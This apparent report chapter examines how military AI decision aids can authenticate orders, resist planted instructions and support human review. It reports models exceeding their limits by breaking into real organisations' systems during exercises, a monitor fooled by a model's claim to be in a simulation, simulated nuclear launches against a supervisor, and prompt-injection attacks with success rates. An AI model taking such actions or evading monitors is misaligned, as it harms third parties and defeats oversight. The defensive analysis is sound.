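When an officer gives an order in plain language, such as "keep an eye on the bridge", a model has to convert it into fixed fields. The safest arrangement is for the officer to see the structured version and sign that.

### Marking and signing prompts

Several research projects have tried to authenticate the text the model itself reads. They differ mainly in how much they rely on the model behaving as intended.

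In *Signed-Prompt*, Suo (2024) replaced the word "delete" in an authorised user's request with "toeowx", and set up models to issue a real deletion command only for that word. No attack succeeded in small tests on two models, but the attackers didn't have the word. One of the models, which was fine-tuned, misread up to 27 per cent of the authorised requests in some groups. Despite the paper's title, "toeowx" is a password rather than a cryptographic signature, so anyone who learns it can use it in any order.

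Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed FATH, which uses new secret tags for each request. The model answers every instruction it finds, but must put its answer to the user between one pair of tags and everything else between another. Ordinary software then delivers only the answer to the user. Attacks almost never worked on GPT-3.5. On Llama 3, attackers who knew the method succeeded in 26 to 34 per cent of attempts in one set of tests. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, later beat FATH on newer models up to 54 per cent of the time. They did this without guessing the tags, by telling the model to copy the planted answer into the part meant for the user even if it noticed the attack.

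Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, moved the cryptography outside the model. A gateway verifies a signed label that marks each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and the model has instructions to obey only trusted text. Successful attacks fell from 260 out of 300 to none, but the attacks were all of one basic type, commands planted in reviews, and they didn't adapt. Peh tested a forged label only once. The signature guarantees that the label is genuine but can't ensure that the model respects it. The gateway also rejects the whole prompt if any label fails verification, so an enemy could put a forged label on the football club's page and stop the aid from reading about the rocket battery.

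Weng and colleagues' system does not let the model decide what it may do. Staff write the steps of a task in advance and sign the start of the list. Each step contains a hash of the next, so nobody can change or reorder them without detection. Software releases one step at a time and compares the model's proposed action with it, including the details. In one test, a version that checked only the opening signature carried out a list whose steps had been swapped. If the order were to cross a bridge and then demolish it, such a swap would destroy the bridge before anyone crossed.

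They also planted text that asked for a payment the user had authorised, but with a different amount or recipient, much as an enemy might change only the grid reference in a real order. Without protection, DeepSeek-Chat made the altered payment in 51.8 per cent of cases and GPT-4o-mini made it in all of them. With protection, neither model ever made it. Protection made the agent only slightly less useful. The protected agent fully completed four of 30 office tasks, and the unprotected agent completed five. When the files contained planted instructions, the protected agent still completed four tasks, but the unprotected agent completed only one.

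The system suits an order whose steps are known beforehand, but not an agent that has to improvise. If a step fails, the software blocks all later steps but doesn't undo earlier ones, which could leave half a column across the river. Like CaMeL, it can't stop planted text from affecting what the model writes.

### Passing limited permissions between agents

An agent often hands part of its work to another. If it also hands over a password, the second agent gets everything the password opens until somebody changes it, and the log can't show which of them acted. A capability token is a narrower alternative. As *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes it, the token is a signed record of who may use it, who granted it, what it applies to and under what limits. Each holder can grant a further token, but only with the same limits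 or tighter ones:

rights granted = rights requested ∩ rights held

The symbol ∩ means whatever appears in both lists.

| Holder | Rights | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Operations officer | Move the drone anywhere in the brigade's area; read all reports and public pages | End of his appointment |
| Planning agent | Move the drone near the bridge; read reports and public pages about the crossing | 4 a.m. |
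| Search agent | Read public pages about the crossing | 2:30 a.m. |

If a hidden comment takes over the search agent, the agent still can't move the drone or open the allied report. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that established web standards can record such a chain but don't narrow the rights at each step. It also warns that actions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, an agent with permission to read a secret report and message a weather service could leak the report by sending its contents to the service.

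In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the software checks every link for cancellation each time somebody uses a token. A drone under jamming can't make that check. Expiry times limit the damage, because an order the brigade can no longer recall will eventually lapse. But if the expiry time is too short, the drone may lose its authority halfway through a task the commander still wants done.

An agent with broad rights can also reveal restricted information to someone with fewer rights, even if nobody breaks into the system. Suppose a clerk may see the brigade's map but not the allied report. He asks the planning agent why the route avoids a wood, and it tells him about the villager. To prevent this, the software has to allow only actions that both the agent and the person asking are permitted to take.

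That rule doesn't stop a harmful request that falls within everyone's permissions. In Leong's tests, text from a validly signed source contained requests for deletions that the agent had permission to make, and the agent made them in 31 of 42 trials. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes having a model score how far each new instruction has drifted from the user's original request. This might catch some of these requests, but it again relies on a judgment that an attacker can try to influence.

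### A genuine order with a false premise

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. The instructions came from the people running the tests and nobody had tampered with them, so signing them would not have prevented the incidents.

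In these cases, the models had to work out that their targets were real, the reverse of the problem NORAD's officers faced in 1979, when they had to recognise a false attack. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, though in most reruns it carried on.

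Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the four incidents and treated them mainly as operational failures. The later assessment also attributed the incidents to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed the incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

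These were hacking exercises run without the usual safeguards, so they don't show how often an agent doing staff work would behave this way, only that an agent may miss a false premise even when it has evidence against it. None of the instructions listed which machines the exercise covered. A structured order could have listed them, and a firewall could have blocked access to all others, whatever the model concluded. Armed forces could similarly use separate keys for exercises and operations, so that live weapons reject exercise orders.

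An order can also state the facts it depends on. In an example from *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a commander sends an unmanned vehicle to carry a wounded soldier. The vehicle must report back if its risk of detection rises above normal or if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. The brigade's order could allow the crossing only if a drone reports after 3:30 that the bridge is standing. Software can check that the report exists and is recent, but not that it is true.

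### What a commander's signature attests

Suppose the aid drafts the order to cross and the brigade commander signs it. The signature proves that somebody or something used his key on that exact text. The signature is the same whether he spent ten minutes on the order, pressed a button without reading it, or let software sign for him. A commander who has to approve 200 drafts in an hour has 18 seconds for each.

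However carefully a person reads, they see only what the AI aid has found. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an agent helps make the decision when it chooses which sources to consult. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for Brazil's armed forces, requires a person to approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons. Each recommendation must come with reasons that the person can trace to its sources. This allows the person to review the recommendation properly, but their approval alone doesn't show that they did.

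If software signs drafts automatically, a comment on a web page can lead to a false order with a valid signature. The recipient's checks would all pass, much as they do when an enemy takes over a drone's control station. A brigade that wants automatic approval for routine matters could give the software a separate key, which other units would accept for fuel deliveries up to a fixed amount but never for orders to move or fire.

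The recipient of an order can't tell from its prose whether a person wrote it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and Google sign certain reasoning and tool calls so that their own systems can recognise them later, but outsiders can't use these signatures to prove where a text came from. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for US federal agencies, requires every chain of delegation to begin with a human, which identifies who started the work but not who read the result.

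The order itself would need to record more:

- which system drafted it, and from which sources;
- who approved it, and whether he approved this order or a general rule that covers it;
- when he opened the draft and when he signed it;
- what he changed.

The commander's signature should cover these fields, and his screen should display the order from the same data he signs. Otherwise the aid could show him one grid reference and send another. These records could still be misleading, since a commander can leave a draft open for ten minutes without reading it. For an order that can't be undone, the recipient can call the commander and ask why he gave it.

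### Human control of nuclear decisions

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in making a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

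The 2022 wording is broader because it covers the information that reaches the President. The 2024 statement concerns only the decision, so a leader could comply with it while relying entirely on an AI system's warning. This difference may soon matter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes American plans to link nuclear command and communications to a wider network in which AI analyses incoming data.

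The commitments are also hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors once measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI system plays a part in another country's launch decisions.

They also cite simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Those were text scenarios with models that are now old, and a model without the launch codes could not launch a real strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for a ban on AI making launch decisions, even under human oversight, and for a ban or tight limits on AI advice about nuclear strategy. It acknowledges the counterargument that AI could strengthen deterrence. Faster analysis might give a President more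 time to decide, but he would still have only minutes to find out if the analysis was wrong.

### Refusing an authenticated order

Major Hering's question about who checks the person giving the order also applies when a machine receives the order. Human subordinates must refuse some orders, such as an order to kill civilians. An agent that carries out every properly signed order removes that safeguard. A commander who wants to commit a crime normally needs many people to cooperate, but with enough such agents he would need very few.

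*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) says that AI systems are generally not considered moral agents and can't be held responsible, but that designers can still build them to refuse certain commands, and people disagree about which ones. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog that ignores the command "go" because a driver is running a red light. The dog has information that its owner lacks, but an AI agent in a headquarters may have less information than the commander, or false information.

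Models can recognise blatantly unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which most of the eight models tested refused more than 90 per cent of 322 requests for help in breaking the laws of war. The paper calls this ability encouraging but fragile. Real unlawful orders are also rarely so explicit. The order to strike the school in Minab would have looked like any other, because the target database listed the school as a military facility.

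False refusals could be far more common than justified ones. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and a model refuses 98 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. It would refuse about 100 lawful orders for each unlawful one it refused. An enemy could cause more false refusals by planting evidence that a target is a hospital, a deception similar to the false warning of friendly troops in Ninh Thuan.

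Illegitimate orders are even harder for an agent to handle. If an officer seizes a headquarters and its cryptographic keys, his orders will pass every check until someone cancels the keys. The agent might read news of the mutiny, but it can't authenticate the news, and an enemy could fake reports of a mutiny to make the agent disobey its real commander.

Many of these problems are smaller if the agent pauses and asks instead of refusing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes software outside the model that blocks an attack that breaks the rules of engagement, or refers it to a named commander. This is a safeguard only if that commander is someone other than the person who gave the order, who could otherwise override the objection. The agent should also never be able to refuse an order to stop. Pausing can still be dangerous, because a battery under missile attack may have a minute to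 fire. For such weapons, the people who write the rules have to decide in advance which risk they prefer, since nobody will have time to answer the agent's question.

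## Human review, testing and the rules that require them

By 2:30 a.m. the brigade's software has finished its technical checks. The decision aid recommends crossing by the bridge at 4 a.m., and an officer has to accept or reject the recommendation.

If an AI aid labels a shape in a drone picture as a tank, the commander can open the picture and look. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) points out that nobody can check a plan or a forecast this way in advance. Even afterwards, failure doesn't prove that a plan was bad, because it may have been the best one available. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can also narrow a commander's options before he knows there was a choice. A summary that left out a rocket battery would do this.

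### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) add in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may favour the system's answer even when other information contradicts it. People may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the system gave no warning. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

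*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a partly hidden aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

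People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the adviser was an AI. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they measured how often people changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes. Most participants were also poor at the task. The average score in untimed practice was 2.65 out of five, barely better than guessing, so many had little to lose by taking advice.

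Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model puts the rates at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was human or AI.

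The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion the bigger problem. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. The design should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice for the cadets, and the paper counts 516. The advice should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of those.

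The comparison has other limits. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Neither group could make the second kind of error, failing to act when no warning is given. The cadets were also answering a survey rather than working through the night in a headquarters.

For *Black Box Warfare*, a 2026 study, researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the aid, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no automation bias but cautions that this is a single study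 with clear limitations. It measured willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a false report. If an enemy has planted the details, showing more of them could make a false recommendation more convincing.

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets in Australia short videos and asked them whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some videos carried labels like those of recognition software. Some of the labels were wrong, and the researchers had warned the cadets that they could be. The labels made no significant difference. In one set of videos, cadets did much worse when the person held a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels didn't significantly help. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken,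 Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. An officer who reads a software summary of the far bank of a river he can't see may depend on the software much more.

### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner's climb accurately. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the airliner was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing when crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

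The crew already believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment didn't automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. Someone checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. In *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, Cox (2018) blames this oversight partly on the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's 27-minute delay.

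One crew member called out falling altitudes although his own display showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which someone convinced of a story misperceives evidence that conflicts with it. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without looking at the display in front of him. The large screens the captain was watching couldn't show altitude, and his attention was on the gunboats. He had about four minutes between learning of the aircraft and firing.

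Cox describes another source of confusion, a reused track number. The ships' linked computers had first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending. That report was authentic, current and true, but it described the jet instead of the airliner.

A nearby frigate, the Sides, also had the airliner on radar. Its captain judged the plane civilian because it was climbing steadily and giving off none of an F-14's electronic signals. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed its crew had a better picture from their better radar. On the Vincennes, an officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

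Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper presents this as a case in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. But Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft and left that to people. The crew therefore misread accurate data rather than overruling a correct identification. Crowe doubted that a correct reading of the altitude alone would have changed the captain's decision, because the aircraft was also approaching fast and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal.

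### Checks and their cost in time

The crew of the Vincennes had the original data, a second ship's view and an officer's doubts about the identification, but no procedure required anyone to consider them before firing. A brigade could require such checks. The times below are invented but plausible for the decision about the bridge.

| Check | What the brigade does | Time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
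| Separate channel | Sends its drone to look at the bridge | 30 minutes | Damage that the camera can't see |
| Original source | Opens the football club's page as well as the summary | 2 minutes a page | A page that is itself false |
| Stated reason to doubt | Has the aid show that its only evidence is a photograph from 5 p.m. | Seconds | Doubts that the software can't recognise |
| Second reviewer | Gives another officer the reports without the aid's answer | 15 minutes | An error in the reports themselves |
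| Extra approval for irreversible acts | Calls division before demolishing the bridge behind the column | 5 minutes | A mistake that division shares |

The second reviewer must not see the first one's answer before judging. Suppose each officer misses 20 per cent of false reports. If they judge independently, both miss only 4 per cent. If the second officer sees the first one's approval and half the time accepts it without looking, both miss 12 per cent. Two reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each independently doubts 5 per cent of true reports and either can stop a report, they hold up almost 10 per cent of true reports.

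Anything that gives readers a reason to doubt an answer should also direct them to the evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs prompt people to verify an answer independently. The review also found that oversimplified or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Waiting can also kill people. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then told its captains that they didn't have to be shot at before responding, and the investigators thought the memory of the Stark had influenced the decision on the Vincennes. For the brigade, a check is worth making if:

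chance of error × chance the check finds it × harm avoided > harm from the delay

Suppose the staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that the bridge is down, and expect 20 casualties if the column arrives and can't cross. The drone would discover the damage nine times in ten, so checking prevents 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 casualties on average. If crossing half an hour later would cause one casualty on average, the column should wait. If the chance is 5 per cent, checking prevents 0.9 casualties on average and the column should go. The staff can reduce the harm from waiting by moving the column to its last covered position while the drone checks the bridge. There is no similar half-measure for a missile launch, which is a reason to require more checks before one.

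Human review also becomes harder as the number of decisions grows. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. At half an hour per target, review would take 50 hours a year for the targets people find and 25 hours a day for those the AI system finds. An army using the system would have to hire more reviewers, strike fewer targets or review each one less carefully.

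### Exercises with planted false reports

To find out whether its reviews work, a headquarters has to try to deceive itself. An exercise could run like this:

1. The organisers write down the true situation, then prepare several kinds of false material, such as a replayed order, an honest witness who is mistaken, a staged scene and a web page with hidden instructions.
2. They mix it with a realistic number of true reports, including some that look suspicious, and don't tell the staff how many are false.
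3. They run the exercise with the staff alone, the aid alone and both together, using comparable scenarios.
4. Halfway through, they announce that one source was corrupt. They then time how long the staff take to find every map symbol, summary and order that relied on it.

The organisers need both the share of false reports that the staff catch (the detection rate) and the share of true reports that they wrongly reject (the false-alarm rate). The detection rate alone is not enough, because a staff that rejected every report would have a perfect one.

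Suppose 1,000 reports arrive overnight and ten are false. Software that flags 90 per cent of false reports and 5 per cent of true ones would flag nine false reports and about 50 true ones. If each flagged report takes five minutes to check, staff would need almost five hours. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce that to about an hour and a half.

Small exercises can make a staff look more reliable than it is. A staff with a true miss rate of almost 14 per cent would still catch all 20 planted reports about one time in 20. The fourth step matters because a warning about a source doesn't remove its earlier reports, as happened with the fabricator's report on Iraq.

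Few published tests measure how well orders and intelligence are authenticated. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are old, and recognition models have improved. In a more recent US Air Force experiment on battle management, experts judged 97 per cent of the best software's plans workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people made unaided. In January 2025 the Pentagon announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts testing language models for military medicine had reported over 800 potential problems.

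No detection or false-alarm rates for Maven under deliberate deception appear to be public. Armed forces have a good reason to keep such rates secret, because an enemy could use them to learn which decoys work. They could still say publicly that they had run a test and what kinds of deception it covered, and give the rates to legislators in private.

### What the rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and tests against enemies who take realistic countermeasures. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It therefore requires such tests for a missile that selects its own target, but not for software that recommends a target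 to an officer firing an ordinary missile.

One proposal is for the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision aids. The directive would then require that one named person be accountable for each engagement, that operators review every AI-generated target at each stage, and that readable records of the model's reasoning be kept. Reviewing 50 targets a day this way would take operators a lot of time. A monitor missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, which shows that reasoning records also have limits.

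The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, comes closer to regulating inputs. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as model tampering and prompt injection. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI suppliers that covers risks including data poisoning. Under section 1533, a team from across the department will write a standard method for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before that method is ready. These provisions concern attacks on models and their data, and a policy could satisfy them without addressing whether staff can recognise a false report sent by a genuine source.

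The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, lists testing and certification among the obstacles to fielding AI quickly, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could relax the department's own testing rules but not the act's. The strategy argues that, for the department as a whole, moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways instead call for more testing because these systems are spreading. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half in 2025, Senator Jack Reed called the decision reckless.

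NATO's principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021, cover decision aids as well as weapons. They call for traceable sources and procedures, and for testing of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life. The alliance's revised strategy of 2024 adds a plan for shared testing facilities. Neither document sets a minimum detection rate, and members apply the principles through their own procedures. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on data quality and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but exempts systems used only for military purposes.

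Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, respect for stated values and controls in proportion to the risk. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, calls it the right policy but cites criticism that it includes little about implementation. The article argues that existing doctrine doesn't settle what standard a soldier must meet when a targeting recommendation comes from AI.

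Nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It calls for training people who use or approve military AI systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce automation bias. Training alone may not be enough. The adviser on the Vincennes who didn't look at his display was fully qualified and had served aboard for five years.
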